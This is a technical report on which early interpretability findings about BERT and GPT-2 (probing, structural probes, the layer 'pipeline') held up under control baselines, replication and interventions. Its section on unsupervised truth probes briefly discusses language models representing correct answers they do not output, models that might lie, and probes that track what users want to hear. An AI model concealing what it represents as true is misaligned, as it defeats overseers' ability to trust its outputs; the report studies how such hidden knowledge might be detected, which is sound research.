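# Which early language model interpretability findings survived later scrutiny

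## The claims, the three kinds of check and the grading

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and output. Engineers choose a language model's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions of numbers the model computes with. Nobody writes down what those numbers mean, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers published many interpretability findings about language models, mostly BERT and GPT-2. Some papers located grammar in particular layers. Others tied a single component to a grammatical relation, or reported where a model stores a fact. Later researchers reran some of the experiments, added comparisons missing from the original papers, and altered the models' internals to see what changed. This report covers how 22 of the best-known claims fared.

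The record still matters because people now cite claims about a model's internals as evidence that the model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes that many interpretability papers assume that understanding a mechanism leads to a safer system, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

### Inside a transformer

BERT and GPT-2 are both transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts by looking up a list of numbers for each token, and then a stack of layers revises every list in turn. A token's list at a given layer is its representation at that layer. In BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, each representation has 768 numbers.

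Each layer revises the tokens' representations in two steps. First, attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes three shorter vectors from each representation: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head scores that token's query against the keys of all the tokens it has access to, then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Its output is the weighted average of the value vectors, or softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of the key vectors. If a head updating "her" puts a weight of 0.8 on "Maria", most of what it adds to "her" comes from "Maria". These weights are easy to display as a map over the sentence, which made them tempting to study.

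In the second step, a feed-forward network processes each token separately. It multiplies the representation by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a simple function to each entry (the 2017 design sets negative entries to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is one neuron. BERT-base has 12 layers, each with 3,072 neurons and 12 heads, for a total of 36,864 neurons and 144 heads.

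The layer adds the results of both steps to what was already there. If we ignore a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues do, a token's representation at any layer is its starting vector plus everything the heads and feed-forward networks have added so far. This makes experiments easier, because a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and let the rest of the model run. The additions also mean that by the middle layers, the vector at "bank" contains a good deal of information about the other words in the sentence.

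Barez and colleagues write that, roughly, attention routes information and feed-forward networks often transform it or retrieve facts. For fact retrieval, they cite papers from 2021 and 2022. This report treats fact retrieval as one of the claims under test rather than as settled background.

### BERT and GPT-2

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a Google model of the same name that was trained to fill in blanks. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random. It replaced 80% of those with a blank marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. The model had to predict the original token in every case. Words on both sides of a blank help with this, so BERT's attention runs in both directions. The model also learned to judge whether one sentence followed another in the original text. Its training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5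 billion words of Wikipedia.

GPT-2 has a simpler task than BERT. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2 as "trained simply to predict the next word in 40GB of Internet text". The model attends only to text on the left, because otherwise it could see the word it has to predict. This restriction is the main architectural difference between the GPT and BERT families. Devlin and colleagues made BERT-base the same size as the first GPT for comparison, and described the two as nearly identical apart from the direction of attention.

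The difference in task shaped researchers' questions. Engineers mostly used BERT to supply representations, which they then adapted to jobs such as question answering, so researchers tended to ask what BERT's representations contain. GPT-2 produces one next word at a time, so a natural question is which components produced that word. Today's chat assistants also predict the next token, using modified attention and feed-forward blocks. They are therefore more similar to GPT-2 than to BERT, and applying a finding about BERT to them requires more evidence than applying one about GPT-2.

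### Two research communities

Linguists and computer scientists in natural language processing (NLP) were already analysing neural networks by 2016. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?* how this work grew. The first BlackboxNLP workshop, devoted to this kind of analysis, met in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular workshops in the field. In 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics gave interpretability its own track at its main conference. The same year, in *A Primer in BERTology*, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT, then about two years old. They warned that different probing methods sometimes led to contradictory conclusions and that most studies had used only one method.

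The second community came from computer vision. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work that traced how the neurons of image models connect into circuits. He wanted to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. Several researchers who did this work moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. Many people from outside NLP joined them, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs and forums such as LessWrong.

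Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language research the newcomers were continuing the existing field without knowing it. NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing probes and other old tools. The same arguments also recurred, especially the one about correlation and causation. "Mechanistic" can now describe work that finds causal mechanisms, any work on model internals, this community's work, or interpretability in general. Because of the split, the most informative test of an old claim may have appeared in the other community's venues under another name.

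*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) puts probing and mechanistic work at about 12% each of the interpretability papers in NLP. The largest category is work that scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output. Its share fell from about 45% in 2017 to about 30% in 2024.

### Three kinds of check

Suppose a paper reports that a probe can tell whether a verb is in the past or present tense from layer 5 of BERT with 95% accuracy. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's representations. The paper concludes that layer 5 represents tense. Other researchers could test that conclusion in three ways.

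They could replicate it by repeating the study with new data, another model or a new seed (the random starting point of a training run). Here they would train a second copy of BERT from a different seed and fit the probe again. Changing the seed can change the results. Rogers and colleagues cite work by Jesse Dodge and others in which the scores of BERT models adapted to standard tasks varied significantly with the starting weights and the order of the training data.

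They could add a control baseline, which repeats the analysis in a setting where the effect should be absent. Here they would fit the probe to a network of the same shape with random weights. If the probe scored 93% there, the original 95% would be very weak evidence about what BERT had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many early probing methods, without proper experimental design, seemed to extract more from random vectors than from trained representations. Other baselines keep the trained model but train the probe on meaningless labels.

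Researchers could also intervene by changing something inside the model and watching the output. For example, they could erase tense information from BERT's layer 5 and see whether the model starts filling blanks with the wrong verb forms. Many interventions are ablations, which remove or neutralise a component to see which abilities the model loses. Another kind, activation patching, copies an internal value from one run of the model into another.

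Each check addresses a different doubt, and passing one is weak evidence that a finding would pass the others. For example, if a probe scores 93% on networks with random weights, it will probably do so for every seed. The finding would then replicate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the networks had learned anything.

All of this still applies. The evaluation protocol that Barez and colleagues proposed in November 2026 includes baselines such as random directions in the model's internal space, repeated runs with different seeds, and ablations compared with removing the same number of random components. Current methods often fall short of these standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability, and none meets all three. Attention weights meet none of them, while probing meets reproducibility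 and gets a "maybe" on the other two.

### Recoverable, used, responsible

Much of the later dispute comes from running three statements together. In the invented example they would be:

- Tense is recoverable from layer 5, because a probe can predict it.
- BERT uses the tense information in layer 5, because changing that information changes BERT's output.
- Layer 5 is responsible for BERT's choice of verb form.

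In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their example is a chat model that refuses harmful requests. If a layer's activity predicts refusal, a researcher may claim that refusal is recoverable from that layer. If overwriting the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may claim that the intervention works under the test conditions. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold under a new kind of jailbreak.

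A probe can decode a property that the model does not use. If a representation identifies the word "walked", a probe can read the tense from it, whether or not any later layer uses tense. Many different probes can also reach the same accuracy by relying on different directions in the representation, so accuracy alone cannot show which of those directions, if any, the model uses.

The step from "used" to "responsible" is harder, and here the arithmetic helps. Barez and colleagues define two scores for a set of components. Necessity is the share of performance that disappears when a researcher ablates the set:

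necessity = 1 − (performance without the set ÷ normal performance)

Sufficiency is the share that remains when only the set is left working:

sufficiency = performance with only the set ÷ normal performance

Suppose a model normally gets 90 out of 100 answers right, but gets 60 without five particular heads and 81 with only those five working. The heads score 0.9 on sufficiency but only 0.33 on necessity. The model still does fairly well without them, presumably because other components can do the same work, so calling these heads "the mechanism" would overstate the finding.

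Joshi and colleagues take necessity to mean that the model's answer to a particular input would have been different without the component, and they regard such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Barez and colleagues, by contrast, accept an average measured over many inputs. Hardly any claim that a component is responsible for a behavior could pass the stricter standard, so the grades below use the looser one, which at least allows claims to be tested.

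To estimate how often papers overreach in this way, Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study on 50 papers from 2021 to 2026, comparing the wording of each claim with the strength of its method. In 53.5% of 185 claims, the wording could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supports. This figure is uncertain. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation under human oversight, and when seven models repeated the exercise with fixed instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. Treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers the main figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured language and that the result is not evidence that the findings are wrong.

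The strength of a claim can depend on a single verb. The study's codebook groups "encodes" with the strongest causal claims, but the same paper's checklist for practitioners treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association only. If even specialists in this problem can use the word both ways, a 2019 paper's claim that BERT "encodes" syntax needs a careful reading before anyone judges it right or wrong.

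### The four grades

Each of the 22 claims gets one of four grades. The last column illustrates each grade using an invented claim, that layer 5 of BERT represents tense.

| Grade | Rule | What it would take in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Held | The claim's own wording stands after an independent check of a different kind from the original evidence. | Erasing tense from layer 5 makes BERT choose wrong verb forms. |
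| Narrowed | The claim stands only for fewer models or tasks, or in a weaker form. | The effect appears in BERT-base but not in the larger BERT. |
| Failed | The checks contradict the claim or remove its support. | The probe does just as well on a network with random weights. |
| Unsettled | The checks conflict or are missing. | Two ways of erasing tense give opposite results, or nobody has tried. |

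The top grade requires a different kind of check because a second probe with the same high accuracy on the same model only adds more evidence of the same kind, with any flaws the first probe had. Joshi and colleagues used a similar scale in their pilot (replicated, partly replicated, failed, no evidence), but a successful repeat is enough for their top mark.

This report grades each claim as the original paper worded it. Later work often overstates findings, and a paper that reported a correlation should not fail because others cited it as proof of a mechanism. Where that happened, the report notes it and assesses the stronger claim separately. One drawback of this rule is that modest claims hold more easily than bold ones. A claim that information is recoverable from a model may need only a good baseline, while a claim that the model uses the information needs an intervention. The grade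 totals therefore partly reflect how carefully authors worded their claims.

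## Probes and the baselines that tested them

Many of the early claims about what language models represent are based on probes. To train a probe for part of speech, a researcher starts with labelled text such as the Penn Treebank, in which annotators gave every word one of 45 tags (singular noun, past-tense verb and so on). The researcher runs the sentences through the language model, saves each word's representation at one layer, and trains a classifier, the probe, to predict the tag from that representation. The language model's weights do not change. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences it was not trained on.

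A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies the representation by a matrix to get one score per tag and picks the tag with the highest score. Other probes are small neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

A probe may score highly because the model worked out from context that "run" is a noun in "a long run". Or the representation may only identify the word, and the probe may have learned from the annotators' labels which tag that word usually gets. John Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares probing to training a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures. Nobody concludes from the classifier's success that the camera learned to recognise objects.

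The second explanation is a serious possibility for part of speech, because most words nearly always have the same tag. Much of the evidence comes from ELMo, a 2018 model with recurrent layers instead of attention. ELMo starts with a vector for each word that ignores the rest of the sentence, and two further layers add context. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) trained a probe on the context-free vectors alone, and the probe still tagged 93.7% of words correctly.

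### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often to keep the mix realistic. If "run" drew the adverb tag, it counted as an adverb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these labels during its own training, so a probe can only predict them by identifying the word and remembering its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

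| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task but very different accuracy on the random labels. The linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while the 1,000-unit probe has over a million, enough to store a label for nearly every word it is given, so its extra 0.1 point on the real task is poor evidence of anything in ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers tagging accuracy but lowers accuracy on the random labels by 12 points, so the large probes of the time were much bigger than the task needed. Dropout, the usual remedy for an oversized network, did not help here.

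On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on random labels (93.0%) than on real ones (92.3%).

Selectivity also cast doubt on an accepted comparison between two of ELMo's layers. Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from the first layer than from the second, which suggested that the first layer represents part of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that words are easier to tell apart in the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses this to look up each word's usual tag. Hewitt adds in his post that the result only reopens the question of which layer is better.

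Their other baseline was an untrained network that mixed context into ELMo's word vectors with random weights. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.1% on it and 97.0% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone showed no benefit from training, but selectivity was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the trained layer.

### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought the whole discussion had started from the wrong place. If probing asks how much a representation reveals about a word's tag, they argued, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information:

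I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the tag T before anyone sees the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's errors put an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however large, and choosing probes for selectivity is a mistake. Pimentel and colleagues pointed out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, even though knowing a language involves a lot of memorising.

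Their more damaging result is a short proof. Assume that BERT never gives two different sentences the same representations, which is almost certainly true of vectors with hundreds of real-valued entries. Then someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence S from its representations. Processing data can never add information, so

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

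The first and last terms are the same, so BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain sentence does. The argument also holds for an untrained network, provided its vectors are all different, so we would learn about English from a perfect probe but nothing about BERT.

I think the proof is right, and that it shows mutual information doesn't measure what most researchers wanted to know, which was whether BERT had put grammatical information into a form that is easy to use. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction", but did not offer one.

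Voita and Titov had posted a candidate a month earlier. Imagine that Alice has the representations and the correct tags, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% of the tags with no compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch, since a tag to which the probe gives probability p costs only −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the tags. If K is the number of possible tags and t₁ the size of the first batch, the total is

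L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch | probe trained on all earlier batches)

This description length is short only if the probe becomes accurate after training on few examples, so two representations can contain the same information and still have very different description lengths.

Description length distinguishes real labels from the control task's random ones better than accuracy does. On ELMo's context-free vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), presumably because a random label never depends on context. But the random labels took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. Of the ten probe designs they tried on these vectors, eight were more accurate on the random labels, but all ten gave a shorter description length for the real labels.

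Description length does not settle the argument about ELMo's layers, though. It puts the first layer ahead, at 96 kilobits against 115, so it agrees with the old accuracy ranking and disagrees with selectivity. Both methods find that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer. They differ over whether that should count in the second layer's favour. (Accuracy is no help as a tiebreaker, since the order of the two layers changed with the probe's seed.)

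### Claim 1: part of speech beyond word identity

Together, these experiments test whether representations encode part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals, and in English the evidence that they do is good. On a larger set of labelled text, Voita and Titov needed 462 kilobits to send the tags using ELMo's context-free vectors, 294 using an untrained network that mixed in context, and 192 using ELMo's trained first layer. Context helps even when random weights mix it in, and training reduces the number of bits considerably further.

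Pimentel and colleagues ran the broadest test, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag starts at 3.61 bits and falls to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context removes another 0.16 bits, or about 4% of the initial uncertainty. The probe did better with BERT in only five of the languages, always by less than 9%. In the other six, including Finnish and Turkish, it did slightly worse.

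A true loss of information is impossible there, because a word's fastText vector depends only on the word, which BERT's representation also identifies. The negative figures must come from probes with limited training data, but they still mean that a strong probe could not extract more from BERT than from fastText's fixed word vectors. BERT did better than bare word identities in all eleven languages, but a probe on bare identities can't handle words absent from its training set, so that comparison overstates BERT's advantage.

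I grade claim 1 as narrowed. It holds for ELMo in English and for multilingual BERT in five of eleven languages, but the gain is small because there was little left to explain. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that probing for part of speech is not very informative. Grammatical relations such as subject and object depend more on context, and on those BERT beat fastText in every language, by up to 12% in English.

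### Reading whole trees from BERT

A list of tags doesn't show how the words in a sentence fit together. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "store" is right next to "was", but the subject of "was" is "chef". Linguists draw this structure as a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In the tree, "chef" is one link away from "was" and "store" is four.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether distances between BERT's vectors match distances in the tree. Raw distances would be a poor guide, because the vectors also contain much that has nothing to do with grammar. Their structural probe therefore learns a single matrix B that keeps the relevant part, and measures the squared distance between words i and j after applying it:

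d(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

Training adjusts B to bring this number as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, over all pairs of words in the training sentences. For a new sentence, the researcher computes the distance between every pair of words and joins the words into the tree with the smallest total length. The score is the percentage of correct links, ignoring their direction and grammatical label.

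| Representation | Correct links (%) |
|---|---|
| ELMo's context-free word vectors | 26.8 |
| None: link each word to its neighbour | 48.9 |
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 59.8 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

The probe's design addresses some of the worries about memorisation. The probe has no hidden layer, uses the same matrix for every sentence, and failed to produce trees from uninformative vectors. The untrained network's 59.8% came mostly from simple variations on linking neighbouring words. Hewitt and Manning also found that B needs only 64 to 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large, which suggests the tree occupies a small part of the space. However, their untrained baseline was a recurrent network like ELMo, and they did not test a BERT with random weights.

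Hewitt and Manning (2019) concluded from their structural probe that entire syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of BERT's vectors. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) suspected that the probe's success depended partly on meaning, since word meanings alone can indicate that "ate" and "pizza" belong together. They replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English sentences with made-up words that had the right endings, as in Lewis Carroll's *Jabberwocky*. For example, "The chef who ran to the store was out of food" might become "The plim who ran to the snoth was out of drabe". The tree stays the same, so a probe that extracts only syntax should do as well as before.

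They trained two kinds of probe on normal text and tested them on both the normal and nonsense versions. Every model's score fell on the nonsense. For the structural probe, they measured how well predicted distances correlated with true ones, and compared this with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over that baseline fell 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037. RoBERTa, a BERT variant, lost 77% of its lead. GPT-2 scored slightly below the baseline that links neighbouring words. The second probe was trained to predict the tree's links more directly. Its scores fell by 15.4 percentage points on average, though BERT still led the best baseline by 20.4 points.

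It is unclear how much of the drop is due to BERT. The probes were trained only on real words, so they may have learned to rely on meaning even if BERT's vectors also contained purely grammatical information. A fairer test would train the probes on nonsense too, but Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not have enough made-up words for that. They drew no conclusion about the models and asked only that people stop citing these probes as proof that BERT has learned syntax. They also noted that the probes predict only trees without directions or labels. A five-word sentence has 125 possible trees of this kind, compared with over a billion when directions and labels are included. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) covers a successor, the Polar Probe, which predicts both directions and labels.

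Recent work on larger models gives some support to the structural probe as a measuring instrument. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) applied it to 13 models and measured the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause. The distance was below a baseline in clauses with a tensed verb (such as "that he left") and above it in clauses with an infinitive ("him to leave"). The trees used for training do not mark this difference, so the probe cannot have learned it from its labels. The ordering held in all 13 models in a control that kept the main verb the same. Activation patching that swapped the main verb also shifted the distances, but that experiment did not measure the effect on the model's output.

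*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with behaviour in 32 open-weight models. If syntax probes measure something the models rely on, models with better probe scores should do better on tests of specific grammatical constructions. Probe scores did not predict those results. Christopher Manning, who helped invent the structural probe, is a co-author. A comparison across models cannot show whether any one model uses its tree-like geometry. The later section "Does the model use the information a probe finds?" describes experiments that erase information from inside a model.

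Claim 2, that syntax trees can be read linearly from BERT, also holds only in a narrower form. A linear probe recovers most links of an undirected, unlabelled tree, far more than the 2019 baselines do. This falls short of the "entire" trees described in the original paper, and some of the probe's accuracy depends on what the words mean.

### A truth probe without labels

People who know grammar can label the data for a grammar probe, but labels for a truth probe are harder to get, because the cases that matter most are those where people don't know the answer or the model's output may mislead them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

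It turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the model's representation of each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from all the "Yes" vectors and does the same for "No", so that the probe cannot just detect the final word. A linear probe turns each vector into a probability that the statement is true, p(yes) and p(no). Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

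consistency = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to one. The second penalises uncertainty, because the probe could otherwise answer 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the penalties are 0.01 and 0.04. If it gives 0.5 to each, the penalties are 0 and 0.25. Training uses no correct answers, so it does not identify which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever orientation scored better.

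Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the unsupervised probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The unsupervised probe also worked on tasks it had not been trained on.

Burns and colleagues' most striking result concerned misleading prompts. When they put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the model represented correct answers internally that it did not output. But the prompt may have confused UnifiedQA without misleading it, because a footnote reports that the model behaved much the same when the examples had correct answers. Burns and colleagues also said that they had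 not tested the method on models that lie.

Their argument depended on truth being one of the few features inside a model that satisfy the consistency conditions. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, a team mostly from Google DeepMind, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no property of a question satisfies them perfectly. For example, a probe could output p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both penalties are zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could express them all.

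The team tested the method on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by classifying movie reviews as positive or negative. The method worked on ordinary prompts. The team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, the level of guessing, and many of the probes, which differed only in their seed, detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

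In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again assigned at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes might only have been detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the answer.

A third experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task was to name the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer when the topic was a company but were accurate on other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate, so the effect was less general here.

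The original probes had probably found the most prominent difference left in the data after averaging removed "Yes" and "No". On a clean set of questions, that difference is often correctness. Burns and colleagues had themselves found that taking the direction of greatest variation, with no consistency condition, gave 70.1% accuracy against their method's 71.2%. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) likewise notes that nothing guarantees that the next most salient feature is knowledge.

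Claim 3, that a probe trained without labels finds what the model believes, failed. The accuracy figures still stand, but the reason for treating them as evidence of the model's beliefs no longer holds. This is a problem for safety work because a model that can represent what Alice thinks can presumably also represent what its users want to hear, and a probe might find that instead.

Most later work on "truth directions" has gone back to using labeled data. Researchers give a model simple true and false statements and look for a direction that separates them. Some evidence suggests that this works better in stronger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the direction for statements in general become more alike as models get more capable. But a direction can still track some other prominent feature instead of truth. *Do Hidden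 States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) answers "Mostly Not". It reports that a direction computed in a standard way picks up whether a text is an answer, and is much worse at identifying *correct* answers than a direction designed for that purpose.

Human labels also bring back the problem that Burns and colleagues were trying to avoid, because they reflect what people know rather than what the model represents as true. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) instead labels each statement with the model's own forced "Yes" or "No" answer. This removes human judgment from the labels, but the probe then learns to predict the model's answers. If the model gives an answer it represents as false, the label will be wrong.

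## Does BERT process language in the order of a textbook pipeline?

Researchers also compared probes from different layers to find where in a model each kind of information is easiest to read. The best-known result is that BERT's layers follow the order of older language software, which often used separate programs to tag parts of speech, then work out the grammar, then deal with meaning. Two papers from 2019 reported a similar order inside BERT, although nobody had designed it to work that way. The idea also influenced engineers. *Where meaning lives* (2026) connects such findings to the common practice of using a model's last layer for tasks that depend on meaning.

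### How the two papers measured depth

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, trained separate probes on each of BERT-base's 12 layers. The input to each probe was a single vector, the representation of a special token at the start of the sentence. They used ten existing tasks in three groups:

- The surface tasks are to predict the sentence's length and which words it contains.
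- The syntactic tasks are to predict the depth of its tree, its top-level phrases, and whether two neighbouring words have changed places.
- The semantic tasks are to predict the main verb's tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, the same for the object, whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, and whether two joined clauses are in the wrong order.

They concluded that surface information is at the bottom of BERT, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top.

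*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) used eight tasks to study the 24-layer BERT-large. The tasks ranged from part of speech through phrases and dependencies to semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Information about a task may be spread over several layers, so the study gave each probe more than one layer at a time and measured depth in two ways.

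For the centre of gravity, the probe receives a weighted average of all the layers, and training sets the weights. If s(ℓ) is the weight on layer ℓ and the weights sum to one,

centre of gravity = Σ ℓ · s(ℓ)

For the expected layer, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the one before. The gain Δ(ℓ) is the improvement in score when layer ℓ becomes available, and

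expected layer = Σ ℓ · Δ(ℓ) ÷ Σ Δ(ℓ)

If a probe gains eight points from layer 1, two each from layers 2 and 10, and none from the others, its expected layer is (8 + 4 + 20) ÷ 12, or about 2.7.

Tenney and colleagues reported that part of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. This order held only on average, they wrote, and semantic information was spread across many layers. Their abstract describes regions of the network as "responsible" for the steps of the pipeline, even though neither paper altered BERT's internals.

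### Where the ten tasks peak

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) reanalysed both papers in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*. Jawahar and colleagues' conclusion is easy to check because they published the accuracy for every task at every layer.

| Task | Group | Best layer | Accuracy there (%) | Accuracy at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | 3 | 96.2 | 69.5 |
| Words contained | Surface | 4 | 69.8 | 49.1 |
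| Tree depth | Syntactic | 6 | 41.3 | 34.7 |
| Top-level phrases | Syntactic | 7 | 84.1 | 76.5 |
| Swapped neighbouring words | Syntactic | 9 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
| Subject number | Semantic | 6 | 88.1 | 84.0 |
| Object number | Semantic | 7 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Tense | Semantic | 9 | 90.0 | 89.5 |
| Swapped clauses | Semantic | 9 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Replaced word | Semantic | 12 | 65.2 | 65.2 |

The surface tasks peak at lower layers than all the others. The syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic tasks peak at layers 6, 7 and 9. The fifth semantic task, the replaced-word task, peaks at the top layer.

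Niu and colleagues put a number on this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and compares tasks two at a time. A pair supports the pipeline if the task from the later stage peaks in a higher layer, and counts against it if that task peaks in a lower one. With a correction for ties,

τ = (pairs for − pairs against) ÷ √(P × Q)

where P is the number of pairs from different stages and Q the number of pairs with different best layers. For all ten tasks this gives (24 − 3) ÷ √(31 × 40) = 0.596, a moderate correlation. But 16 of the 24 supporting pairs include a surface task. Without the surface tasks, the result is (8 − 3) ÷ √(15 × 23) = 0.269. Niu and colleagues also tried giving every task a layer of its own, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. The correlation was then 0.455 with the surface tasks and 0.049 without them.

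The best layers are also uncertain. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5% and 90.0% from layer 6 to layer 12, so a slightly different probe could easily have peaked at a different layer.

The task labels are also a problem. A reviewer objected that tense, subject number and object number are arguably matters of grammar. Niu and colleagues agreed but kept the standard grouping, which treats them as semantic. If those three tasks count as syntactic, the same formula gives 0.60 for the eight non-surface tasks, with no pair in the wrong order. That leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to establish a pipeline, but it makes 0.269 weak evidence against one.

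The result for surface features is firmer, though part of it has little to do with what BERT learned. Jawahar and colleagues also probed a BERT with random weights. Its layer 3 predicted sentence length almost as well as the trained model's, and from layer 6 upwards it did better, by 21.4 points at layer 12. Training seems to make length harder to recover from the higher layers. Identifying the words in a sentence does depend on training, since the random network scored close to zero on that task at every layer.

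### Two measures that disagree

For Tenney's eight tasks, Niu and colleagues calculated how closely each measure of depth follows the pipeline order. The expected layer correlates very strongly with that order (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005), but the centre of gravity correlates only weakly (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), and a correlation that size could easily arise by chance. The case for the pipeline in this paper therefore depends on whether the expected layer measures depth.

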